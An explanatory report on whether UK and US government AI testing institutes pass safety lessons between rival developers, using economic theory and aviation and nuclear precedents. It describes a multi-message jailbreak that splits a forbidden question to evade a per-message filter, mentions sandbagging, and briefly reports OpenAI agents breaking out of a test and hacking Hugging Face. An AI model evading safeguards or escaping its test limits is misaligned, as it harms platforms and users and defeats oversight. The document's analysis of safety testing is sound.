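# Do government AI safety institutes carry safety lessons between rival AI developers?

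## The institutes, the developers and what a hub would have to do

The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government institute that tests the most capable artificial intelligence models, often before their public release. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It has had three names since 2023 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both institutes work with several developers, the companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are commercial rivals, and they give the institutes access to their models under voluntary agreements.

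Testers who have attacked one company's model know things about its defences that its competitors do not, and they may attack a competitor's model next. An institute could therefore serve as a hub, learning a safety lesson at one developer and passing it to the others without the rivals having to deal with each other. Whether either institute does this depends on the kind of lesson and how it would reach the other developers.

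### Origins, names and money

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It had around £100 million and, within a year, dozens of researchers. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced its present name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute was already testing for many of these risks. *Our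 First Year*, a November 2024 review by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, listed tests covering cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society.

The institute's place in Whitehall has been less clear since Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 30 November its website, where its two directors had just published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the MPs' letter in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) went to an AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a merged department for business, innovation, science and trade. The Cabinet Office also announced the institute's new vice-chair in September.

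The American institute dates from the same month as the British one. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, set it up as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki entry, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety", and the mission changed too. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, including the spread of American AI abroad and competition with China. The name CAISSI was in use by 12 October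 2026, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story about plans to move three of the centre's officials.

Under its new name, the centre still leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists ensuring American dominance of international standards as part of the centre's mission. A hub for American developers would fit that mission more easily than one that serves foreign developers on equal terms.

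The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to AP's November 2026 report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The US figure has not changed for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's July article *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill then before Congress would double it, and the bill's sponsor thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the British government promised a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

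A hub needs staff to pass on lessons as well as to run tests. Someone has to write up the finding, remove anything that would identify the first developer or expose its secrets, and judge whether the others are likely to have the same problem. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen people at the US institute in 2024, and the White House science adviser told Congress in 2026 that the government struggled to recruit testers who could earn far more at private firms.

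### Who gives access to whom

Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model. Araujo and colleagues treat the lack of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the first institutes, and the US centre still describes its agreements as voluntary. In Britain, a Commons committee expressed "major concern" in May 2024 that the institute could not access developers' future models, as Research Professional News reported. That November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords was still asking for a law, in a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The peer said the institute had found ways around the protections on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before launch, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with a release anyway. The peer wanted a power to delay or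 stop such releases. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

Access therefore depends on who has agreed to what. Four official accounts cover most of these arrangements. The American ones are NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (August 2024) and *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). The British ones are Ilott and Leung's review and, from a year later, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by the institute's director at the time.

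| Developer | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Joint testing by November 2024; memorandum with the UK government by December 2025 | Agreement, 29 August 2024 |
| Anthropic | Joint testing by November 2024; memorandum with the UK government by December 2025 | Agreement, 29 August 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Joint testing by November 2024; research partnership, late 2025 | Agreement, 5 May 2026 |
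| Cohere (Canada) | Memorandum with the UK government by December 2025 | Not in NIST's two announcements |
| Microsoft | Not in the 2024 and 2025 reviews | Agreement, 5 May 2026 |
| xAI | Not in the 2024 and 2025 reviews | Agreement, 5 May 2026 |
| Meta | Not in the 2024 and 2025 reviews | Not in NIST's two announcements |

A gap in the table does not prove there was no contact. Ilott and Leung named three companies as "among" those that had worked with the institute, so there may be others. Both institutes also test models that anyone can obtain, which requires nobody's consent. In April 2026, the US centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that the public can download.

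OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind deal with both institutes, so either one is well placed to carry a lesson among those three. For Microsoft and xAI, the clearest private channel is the US institute. The two institutes signed a cooperation agreement in April 2024 and had run several joint tests by that November. US AISI also planned to work closely with its British partners on its feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. So a lesson that one institute learns from a developer could reach another developer through the other institute.

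### What the testers do

A model evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, or of how it behaves under pressure. Ilott and Leung describe three methods. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model and give a quick indication of its abilities. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat use realistic scenarios to try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift studies resemble clinical trials. Some participants, perhaps novices, attempt a potentially harmful task with the model's help, and the testers measure how much that help improves their performance.

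A pre-release test (NIST's term is "pre-deployment") evaluates a model before the public can use it, so the developer can still change the product. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and by December 2025 UK AISI had tested more than 30 models. The totals are not directly comparable, since one model can go through several evaluations.

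A safeguard is a measure to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The developer may train the model to refuse, or add a separate filter that reads what users type and what the model answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden question as fiction. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden questions, so it is far more serious than one that works only once.

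Testers want to know how dangerous a model would be without safeguards and how well its safeguards hold. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, testers learn little about its underlying capabilities. Developers therefore often give the US centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. To test the safeguards, the testers attack the protected version. Beaumont reported that such work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks had found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Neither kind of test ends in official approval. UK AISI never endorses a model as safe, and Ilott and Leung said that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

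### What an institute can know

"Safety lesson" covers several things that would travel very differently between rivals.

The most concrete kind of safety lesson is a specific weakness, such as a jailbreak that works on a given model. It may be urgent for a rival whose model shares the flaw, but it is worthless to other developers and loses value once developers fix the flaw. It can also help people who want to misuse the model.

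An institute may also learn how a safeguard is designed, including what a filter checks, how the developer trained it, what it misses and how many innocent users it blocks. Testers can attack a system they know nothing about, but they can find weaknesses much faster if the developer explains the design. A developer would probably guard a good design more closely than a list of past jailbreaks, because rivals could copy the design instead of doing the research themselves.

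Test methods are different because the institutes develop many of them themselves. UK AISI has worked on ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test, and has built a benchmark for early signs that a model can copy itself. An institute can share its own method without revealing anything about a developer, though it may have learned what works by trying the method on developers' models.

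A capability result records how well a model performed, for example on a set of hacking tasks. A rival can treat it as a warning about what its own next model may be able to do. Before the tested model launches, the result also gives rivals commercial intelligence.

An institute learns that a model has caused harm or escaped its limits only if the developer reports the incident or the news gets out. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Other developers had an obvious interest in how it happened. In September the Commons science committee was still asking the minister what reporting requirements existed.

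Methods are the easiest thing for an institute to share, but rival developers would probably most like to know about weaknesses and their fixes. An institute might share its methods widely and still disclose each weakness only to the developer concerned, so evidence that it shares methods doesn't show that it shares weaknesses.

### Three ways out

Institutes brief their own governments, and UK ministers describe informing government as a main purpose of UK AISI. These briefings do not in themselves reach any developer. Knowledge can reach developers in three ways, and a hypothetical case shows how they differ.

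Suppose a developer, Alder, protects its model with a filter that checks each message separately. A tester at the institute gets past the filter by splitting a forbidden question into six innocent-looking messages and combining the six answers. Alder can fix this by making the filter check the whole conversation.

The institute tells Alder what it found, and Alder changes the filter. Feedback here means what an institute tells the developer whose model it tested. Alder's model is now safer, but its rival Birch doesn't know about the finding or the change.

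The institute could also privately suggest that Birch check whether its own filter reads whole conversations. This is onward transfer, in which a lesson from one developer's model passes privately to another developer. The institute need not mention Alder. If the same tester later tries the six-part trick on Birch's model and reports that it worked, Birch receives what appears to be ordinary feedback, though the idea came from Alder. This may be the most natural form of onward transfer, and it is very hard to see from outside.

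Or the institute could publish, by describing the attack in a paper, recommending whole-conversation filters in a guidance document, or adding the six-part attack to a free testing tool. Publication reaches Alder, Birch and a third developer, Cedar, which has never given the institute access to its models.

Alder's lesson reaches its rivals only if the institute passes it on to them or publishes it. An institute that does neither is not a hub, even if it gives every developer excellent feedback.

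Feedback is the easiest of the three to document, because both institutes and developers like to mention it. A developer may write in its report on a new model that the institute found a flaw and the company fixed it. On the institutes' side, Beaumont claims that UK AISI's work with developers has led to concrete fixes, but this does not show that the lessons reached other developers.

The best evidence of onward transfer would be a statement from the institute or from Birch that a warning had come out of tests on another company's model. A term in an agreement that permits such warnings would show only that they could happen. If Birch fixed the flaw soon after the institute tested Alder, and before anyone published it, that would suggest a warning had passed, but Birch's own staff or a contractor who works for both companies might have found the flaw. The lack of a public trace is weak evidence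 that nothing passed, because a discreet institute would leave none. It is still some evidence, since developers who thank institutes for feedback might be expected to thank them now and then for a warning.

Publication leaves a dated document, but someone still has to show that the lesson came from a developer's model and that a rival used it. For example, Ilott and Leung reported in 2024 that some of the leading developers were using Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. That is good evidence that the software reached developers, but not that it contained anything learned from one developer's model. They also wrote that the institute could not release all its results, because many contain sensitive material. Cedar would therefore probably read that filters should look at whole conversations, but would have to work out the six messages for itself.

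## Economic theory: when rivals will share through a third party

### The disclosure problem

Birch would gain from knowing that a forbidden question, split into six messages, gets past Alder's filter. Alder knows this and Birch could pay for it, but such sales tend to fail. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the classic explanation, which is that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing.

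Alder could announce that it knows of a serious flaw that Birch's filter may share, and name a price. Birch can't judge the price without hearing what the flaw is, and once it has heard, it can fix its own filter without paying. Arrow expected buyers in this position to use a rough guide, such as what the same kind of information had been worth in the past. Birch would then offer the price of an average warning, which is too much for a trivial flaw and too little for a serious one.

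The problem would disappear if Alder could control how others used the lesson after hearing it. Economists use the word appropriability for how much of the gain from its knowledge a firm can keep. Arrow thought that the law could raise appropriability only so far. A firm that uses its knowledge in a product reveals part of it, employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and it is hard to say where one idea ends and a similar one begins. His example was the discovery that a metal resists high heat. Anyone who uses the metal for that purpose is using the discovery, but so is another inventor who hears the news and tests chemically related metals. Similarly, Birch would learn something just from hearing that Alder's filter had failed on long conversations.

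Weak appropriability also has an advantage, because lessons spread more easily when their owners can't keep others from using them. Passing on a lesson often costs very little, so the best use of an existing lesson is to give it to everyone who can use it. But a firm that expects to lose its discoveries to competitors has less reason to look for them, and a hub among developers would face the same tension. Arrow's remarks on insurance suggest a related risk. Fire insurance weakens an owner's motive to prevent fires, and a developer that expects free warnings might likewise spend less on its own testing.

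A publicly funded institute avoids one part of the problem because it doesn't need to sell what it learns, so Birch doesn't have to put a price on a warning before hearing it. Arrow saw a strong case for central decisions where information is costly to pass on and buyers cannot judge it in advance. But the institute must first learn the lesson from developers, who can foresee that it may reach their rivals.

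### Why competitors hold back

Apart from price, Alder has a reason to keep quiet because the buyer is a competitor. Two models from the 1980s became standard ways of thinking about this.

Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin (1988) described two firms that make the same product and do research to lower their costs. A fraction β of each firm's research spills over to the other, so research that lowers a firm's own cost by one unit lowers its rival's by β. The rival's sales then change in proportion to 2β − 1. They fall when β is below one half, because the rival's costs drop too little to keep up, and rise when β is above one half. In that second case, firms that set their research budgets together do more research than firms that decide separately, which do too little because each ignores the benefit to the other.

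The firms in that model cannot choose how much spills over. In Michael Katz's (1986) model, firms can agree in advance on how to share both the costs and the results of research. Each firm weighs its own gain against the ground it loses to competitors, but has no reason to count the benefit to competitors or their customers, so it tends to share less than would be best for everyone. Katz concluded that industry-wide agreements do the most good when the members don't compete hard in the product market, and when they cover basic research rather than development. Leading AI developers compete hard, and knowledge of the flaws in one company's filter is much closer to development than to basic research. Methods for testing models are closer to basic research, which is another reason to expect them to spread more easily than weaknesses and fixes.

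Developers may lose less by sharing safety knowledge than by sharing most other knowledge. A scandal at one developer, Birch, could bring in rules that also bind its rival, Alder, so Alder benefits somewhat if Birch's model is safe. But some customers choose a developer because they think its models are safer, and Alder would not want to lose that advantage by sharing. Theory can't settle which effect is larger.

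### Paying firms to share

A payment might overcome the reluctance. *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures* (Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington, 1991) shows when it would, for companies that share knowledge through a joint venture while still competing in research and in the market. In the model, each firm first learns privately how much it knows and decides how much to reveal to the other members. Each then does its own research, which either produces an innovation or fails, and finally the firms compete to sell. A firm can hide knowledge but can't exaggerate it, because the others can check whatever it reveals.

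The firm that reveals the most becomes the leader. If exactly one of the other firms succeeds, it pays the leader a fraction of the innovation's value. If several succeed, only one of them may use the innovation, and it pays the leader the full value. The leader therefore profits when its competitors do well. With N firms, these licence fees are enough to get firms to reveal all their knowledge if firms at the lowest level of knowledge would each still succeed with a probability of at least 1/N, or one in five for a group of five.

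The licence fees can fail when knowledge is rare and valuable. A firm that is probably the only one to know something important can reveal a small part of it, still rank as leader, and use the rest to try to win alone. In the model, a fixed charge that the other firms pay before they start their research solves this problem, provided the leader can also limit how many take part. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledged that this raises obvious antitrust concerns. Knowledge of a serious new jailbreak, or of a good defence against one, looks like the rare and valuable case. Fixing a filter also earns Birch no separate profit from which to pay a licence fee.

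The model needs an impartial overseer to certify which firm has revealed the most. In a footnote, the paper suggests "a government representative with sophisticated research skills" and mentions the engineers from Japan's trade ministry who helped to manage a semiconductor consortium. A government institute with technical staff fits this description well. But a hub would have a much harder job than the model's overseer, because it would have to carry lessons between firms that reveal nothing to each other. The overseer only compares what firms have already chosen to reveal to each other.

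Bhattacharya and colleagues also assumed that the best-informed firm has nothing to learn from the rest, which is probably wrong for safety. Alder may understand filters while Birch is better at training a model to refuse. Bhattacharya and colleagues thought that firms with complementary knowledge might be less reluctant to share if they were certain of receiving something useful in return. Repeated dealings might help too, since a firm may share today if it expects others to do so later. But complementary knowledge also makes it harder to say who has contributed the most and what reward that deserves.

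*The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) describes a different way around Arrow's problem, for an inventor who sells an idea outright to competing buyers without legal protection. In the model, the inventor reveals part of the idea, which both of the two buyers can use for free, and stakes some of its own money on the rest, for instance by agreeing to pay the buyer if the product earns nothing. An inventor with little left to reveal would find that bet unattractive, so the buyers can infer how good the hidden part is and bid for it. The less money the inventor can stake, the more of the idea it has to give away and the less it earns.

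The winning buyer is paying for exclusivity, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a firm earns 100 if it alone succeeds and nothing if both firms do. The public part of the idea gives each firm a 40% chance of success, so each expects 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 24. The hidden part raises a firm's chance to 70%. If only one firm gets it, that firm expects 42 and the other 12, so winning it rather than losing it to the rival is worth 30. If both firms get it, each expects only 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 21, which is less than the 24 each expected without it. Customers would prefer that both firms have it, since the chance that at least one product succeeds rises from 64% when neither has it to 91% when both do.

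A market in ideas tends to deliver a lesson to one competitor, while a safety hub should deliver it to all of them. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *How to License Intangible Property*, similarly found that an independent laboratory licensing an innovation to competing firms typically has too little incentive to spread it. They also found that when a joint venture owns the innovation, firms outside the venture are worse off. A government institute does not profit from making a lesson scarce, so it lacks the laboratory's motive for restricting it. But if it shared lessons only with the developers that work with it, an outside developer such as Cedar could still be worse off.

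Confidentiality agreements are the obvious legal protection for someone who has to reveal an idea to sell it. But *Attracting skeptical buyers* (Anton and Yao, 2008) points out that sellers often waive their confidentiality rights because sceptical buyers are more willing to take part without them. An institute could make this waiver unnecessary, because it can promise Alder confidentiality without asking Birch to sign anything.

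### What a broker adds

A broker decides what knowledge passes from its holders to its users, who receives it and in what form. *Intermediation and the role of intermediaries in innovation* (Howells, 2006) reviews the research on such go-betweens and sorts their work into types, with testing as one type and gatekeeping and brokering as another. An organisation can be very good at testing without doing any gatekeeping or brokering.

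*Technology Brokering and Innovation in a Product Development Firm* (Hargadon and Sutton, 1997) describes how brokering works from day to day. The researchers spent about two years observing IDEO, an American firm that designs products for other companies. IDEO had worked in at least 40 industries, and the researchers listed 30 of its products that used ideas from outside the client's industry. For example, the leak-proof nozzle on a water bottle came from an earlier shampoo bottle, and a docking station for a portable computer combined an eject mechanism like a video recorder's with a cheap motor of the kind found in toys.

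Hargadon and Sutton divided the process into four steps. IDEO first needs access to industries that don't know each other's solutions. Its designers then acquire those solutions by working on the products, and store them by remembering them and by knowing which colleague knows what. They retrieve an old solution when a new problem resembles it. Much of the retrieval happens when people talk. Designers bring colleagues from other projects into brainstorming sessions, and raise problems at Monday morning meetings of the whole office. Managers who know about all the projects send people to the right colleague. Designers also gain status by helping with other people's projects, and lose it if they struggle alone and then produce a poor design.

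A testing institute could follow the same steps. If its testers work on Alder's model in March and Birch's in June, they have access to both. They acquire the six-message trick by inventing it. If the tester who invented it leaves in April before anyone writes it down, the institute loses it. If the institute keeps a separate team for each developer to protect secrets, the trick may stay with the team that found it. That separation would reassure Alder but stop the institute from working as a hub.

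IDEO is weaker evidence of whether rivals would allow any of this, because a toymaker loses nothing when a computer company borrows its motor. The researchers saw some brokering between companies in the same industry, with care over intellectual property, but they focused on ideas that moved between industries. They quote the sociologist Peter Marsden, who described brokers as serving parties "lacking access to or trust in one another". IDEO's clients mostly lacked access to each other's industries, whereas Alder and Birch know each other's business well but lack trust. Better evidence comes from industries where brokers work between direct competitors.

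### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts of the problem fit together. Nobody has measured the real values for AI developers.

Alder and Birch each have one safety lesson that the other lacks. A firm gains b = 3 from receiving the other's lesson in full. It loses c = 5 when its own lesson reaches the rival in full, because the rival learns about the product's design along with the flaw. If they swap lessons directly, each gains 3 and loses 5, a net of −2, so neither agrees. Each firm benefits from a direct swap only when b is larger than c.

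Now a broker collects both lessons, removes the details that would hurt their owners, and passes on the rest, which carries a share s = 0.6 of the value. Each firm receives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The details may still leak, with probability p = 0.1, through a careless email, a departing employee or an overly detailed report. The expected loss from a leak is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so each firm ends up with 1.3. (This ignores the small extra benefit to whichever firm receives the leaked details.) Both firms would therefore accept a swap through the broker that they would refuse without it, as long as sb is greater than pc. With these numbers, that means a leak risk below 36%.

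An institute can also be too careful with secrets. Suppose it separates its teams so strictly that the leak risk falls to 0.02, but only 0.2 of the value gets through. Each firm then gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the institute lets its staff talk freely, perhaps 0.9 of the value gets through with a leak risk of 0.4, and each firm gets 2.7 − 2.0 = 0.7. Both payoffs are lower than 1.3.

In the example so far, only participants receive anything, but a government institute may well publish what it learns. If Alder gives the institute access and Birch doesn't, Birch can still read the published version of Alder's lesson and gain 1.8, with no risk to its own secrets. Birch will take part only if it gets something else in return, most obviously feedback, which is worth f. If the institute publishes, a developer gains from joining only if f is greater than pc.

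The table sets f at 1 and shows what a firm gets when its rival has joined.

| What the institute does with lessons | Leak risk | Firm joins too | Firm stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes them | 0.1 | 1 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Publishes them | 0.3 | 1 + 1.8 − 1.5 = 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Shares them with members only | 0.1 | 1 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 2.3 | 0 |
| Shares them with members only | 0.3 | 1 + 1.8 − 1.5 = 1.3 | 0 |

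With a low leak risk, feedback covers the cost and both firms join under either rule. At p = 0.3, neither joins under the publication rule, because each would rather stay out and read about the other's lesson. In this prisoner's dilemma, both get 0, but each would get 1.3 if both joined.

If the hub shares lessons only with members, firms can't free-ride, so at p = 0.3 a firm gains by joining if its rival has joined. But the first firm to join, a case the table leaves out, has nobody to learn from and gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so each may wait for the other. Joining is sure to benefit a firm, whatever its rival does, only when f is greater than pc. Good feedback therefore matters even to a hub meant to spread lessons, because it can bring in the first member and keep the others from leaving once they can read the results for free.

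A members-only hub also leaves out Cedar, whose users may be just as exposed to a dangerous flaw. The institute could compromise by warning its members first and publishing the lesson once they have fixed the flaw. Members would have a temporary advantage over outsiders, and Cedar would eventually learn of it too.

### Where the institutes differ from the example

In the example, each firm already has a lesson and decides whether to hand it over, but an institute finds many of its lessons itself. Alder may not know that its filter has a flaw until the tester reports it, so it can't withhold that knowledge as the firms in Bhattacharya and colleagues' model can. Alder makes its decision earlier, when it chooses how much access to give. It can offer the institute two weeks with the finished product, or two months with the design documents and a version without safeguards. A reluctant developer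 may therefore sign an agreement and then give shallow access, so counting signed agreements would not show how much access institutes get.

The institute can also deal with Arrow's problem more easily when it finds the lesson itself. If the tester tries the six messages on Birch's model and they work, Birch has proof that the lesson matters. Because the tester invented the trick, using it on Birch's model need not reveal anything Alder told the institute in confidence. Alder may still object that the tester would never have thought of it without studying Alder's filter, and Alder's agreement with the institute may or may not support that objection.

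A safety lesson stripped of its details may still tell a rival something it wants to know. In *Little patents and big secrets*, Anton and Yao (2004) studied innovators whose disclosures help competitors in two ways: competitors can copy what is disclosed, and they can infer from it how large the innovator's advance was. When legal protection is weak, the most valuable advances are the ones innovators have most reason to keep secret. A safety warning could similarly reveal a capability. If the institute advises Birch to strengthen its safeguards on a particular kind of laboratory work, Birch may guess that another company's new model has become good at it.

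To prevent such guesses, the institute would have to make its warnings vaguer or wait until the model is on sale. In the example, a vaguer warning means a smaller s. With s = 0.3, each firm receives 0.9, which still covers a leak cost of 0.5 but not the cost of 1.0 at a leak risk of 0.2. Waiting protects the developer better, but a warning about a jailbreak becomes less useful each week because attackers have more time to find the jailbreak themselves.

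The biggest gap in the example is that the broker has no interests of its own and no power over the firms. The same is true of the government overseer that Bhattacharya and colleagues imagined. A real institute belongs to a government that may regulate a developer, investigate it, buy from it or restrict its exports. A finding about Alder's model could therefore reach the public, a minister or an enforcement agency as well as Birch.

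Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a finding leads the government to act against the developer, and that such action would reduce the developer's payoff by 10. The expected value of joining then falls by 1. At a leak risk of 0.1, a firm whose rival has joined would get 1.3 from joining and 1.8 from staying out and reading what the institute publishes. The hub loses its members even though it protects their secrets as well as before. Political events can have the same effect by making developers think such action is more likely, which is why the events of 2026 matter for the institutes' neutrality.

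Government power can also push developers to join the institute. A company may fear that if it refuses, officials will trust it less or the government will replace a voluntary scheme with a compulsory one. It may therefore join even if the feedback alone doesn't justify it. A developer that joins for this reason would probably give as little access as it could without causing offence.

### Conditions for a working hub

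For an institute to work as a hub, rival developers have to take part, the institute has to retain and reuse what it learns, and enough of each lesson has to reach the other developers after the institute has protected the developer it came from. The table lists the conditions that follow from the theory and what should be observable if each holds.

| Condition | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
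| The institute tests several rivals' models while its lessons are fresh | Tests of different developers' models overlap or follow closely, with some of the same testers |
| Feedback is worth more to a developer than the risk of a leak | Developers credit the institute with particular fixes, renew their agreements and give deeper access over time |
| The institute can separate a general lesson from its owner's secrets, and may use it elsewhere | Agreements protect confidential details but leave the institute free to share or reuse general findings |
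| Testers remember lessons and apply them to the next model | An attack that worked on one developer's model turns up in tests of another's, or in a shared tool |
| What remains of a lesson still helps a rival | Rivals change their safeguards soon after a warning or a publication, and some say why |
| Outsiders can't get everything without joining | Members receive lessons earlier or in more detail than the public, and new developers ask to join |
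| Findings seldom lead to government action against the developer | Developers keep giving access during disputes with the government, and foreign developers get equal treatment |

Fixes credited to the institute, renewed agreements and deeper access are weaker evidence that it carries lessons between developers than an attack reused on a rival's model or a change in a rival's safeguards. The first three would also appear if the institute were simply a good testing service.

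## Evidence from brokers between rivals in other industries

For decades, airlines and nuclear plant operators have given outside organisations confidential information about their failures so that other operators could learn from it. Rival companies that share an auditor and rival start-ups that share an investor also deal with a third party who knows their competitors' secrets. But some of these firms try to avoid the arrangement, and others seem to be worse off for it.

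### Aviation: confidential reports

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). The crew told United, but no system existed for telling other airlines.

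The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, helps to pay for the system and offers legal protection to people who report, but the space agency NASA runs it. This puts a buffer between those who report lapses and those who police aviation, as AOPA, an association of American pilots, explains. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a report goes through these steps:

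1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of a cabin crew sends a report online or by post. A strip at the top holds the sender's name and address.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can fix it.
3. If a report needs closer study, an analyst may phone the sender with questions. Analysts also combine reports about the same event.
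4. NASA returns the strip to the sender as proof of the report, removes any other identifying details and destroys the original. It removes the names of companies as well as people, according to NASA (2017).
5. The anonymous record enters a database that anyone can search.

Pilots also have a reason to report honest mistakes, because reporting can protect them from punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. The returned strip proves that the pilot reported in time. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, cases that show incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

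By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. One alert that year concerned a holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while they wait, near the Gipper radio beacon. An FAA office found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for the loop, and expected the charts to be corrected by 5 October. Every airline that used the chart would benefit without needing to know who had noticed the error. Lessons also spread through the database, which users had searched more than 420,000 times, according to a recent issue of *CALLBACK*, NASA's monthly newsletter of report excerpts.

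These figures measure activity, and nobody can say how many accidents the system has prevented. Reporting is voluntary, so SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in an aviation safety reference site, warns against statistical claims based on the number of reports. The reporters are also individuals who fear punishment, so their willingness to report is weak evidence that companies would share knowledge that might help a competitor.

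### Aviation: pooled flight data

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) is a closer parallel to a hub for AI developers, because the airlines themselves hand over data. The FAA chose MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to run the sharing and analysis. According to ASIAS, MITRE keeps the airlines' data in de-identified form, under agreements with participating operators. The data include digital flight recordings and safety reports by flight crews and mechanics, which MITRE combines with public information about traffic, weather and procedures.

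Airlines get the results back as industry-wide recommendations and benchmarks. In 2008 ASIAS finished its first study, of the alarms that warn a crew when an aircraft is too close to the ground. One airline might see a few such alarms on a particular approach and blame its crews, but alarms from many airlines would suggest a problem with the approach itself. According to ASIAS, the study led the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, to adopt three safety measures in 2009. They were meant to prevent crews from flying a working aircraft into the ground, as the crew of TWA 514 had done. Since 2010 each airline has also been able to compare its safety record with an anonymous average.

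By 2019, 47 airlines, 88 operators of business aircraft and five manufacturers had joined, according to the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2019). Joining cost business operators little, and security was tight. But recruiters traced the operators' willingness to groundwork on pooling flight data that had begun about 15 years earlier (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Peripheral Vision*). An AI safety institute shouldn't expect the same trust after two or three years.

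The evidence that ASIAS made flying safer is weaker than the evidence that it got airlines to share data. MITRE's *Asia Pacific Nations Collaborate to Improve Aviation Safety* repeats the view that ASIAS dramatically improved the safety of American commercial aviation, but MITRE runs the ASIAS analysis and has an interest in the claim. There is no comparison with similar airlines that stayed out, and aircraft and training were also changing at the time.

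### Nuclear power: lessons with names attached

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same error in September 1977, after the same kind of valve stuck open, but their reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors had urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

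American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), comes from a belief in the industry that an accident at one plant would threaten all the others.

INPO's staff collect reports of unusual events from American plants, pick out the ones that matter to other plants and send recommendations to all operators. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, then check whether each plant has acted on the recommendations. The inspection reports go to the utility and are not made public.

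In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO sent the other operators a report on the case, with the plant's name in the title, and recommended that managers look for unexplained warning signs at their own plants.

INPO can therefore spread a lesson without hiding where it came from. It rates each plant, and Rees describes meetings where chief executives learned how their peers' plants had scored, which put pressure on those with poor results. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

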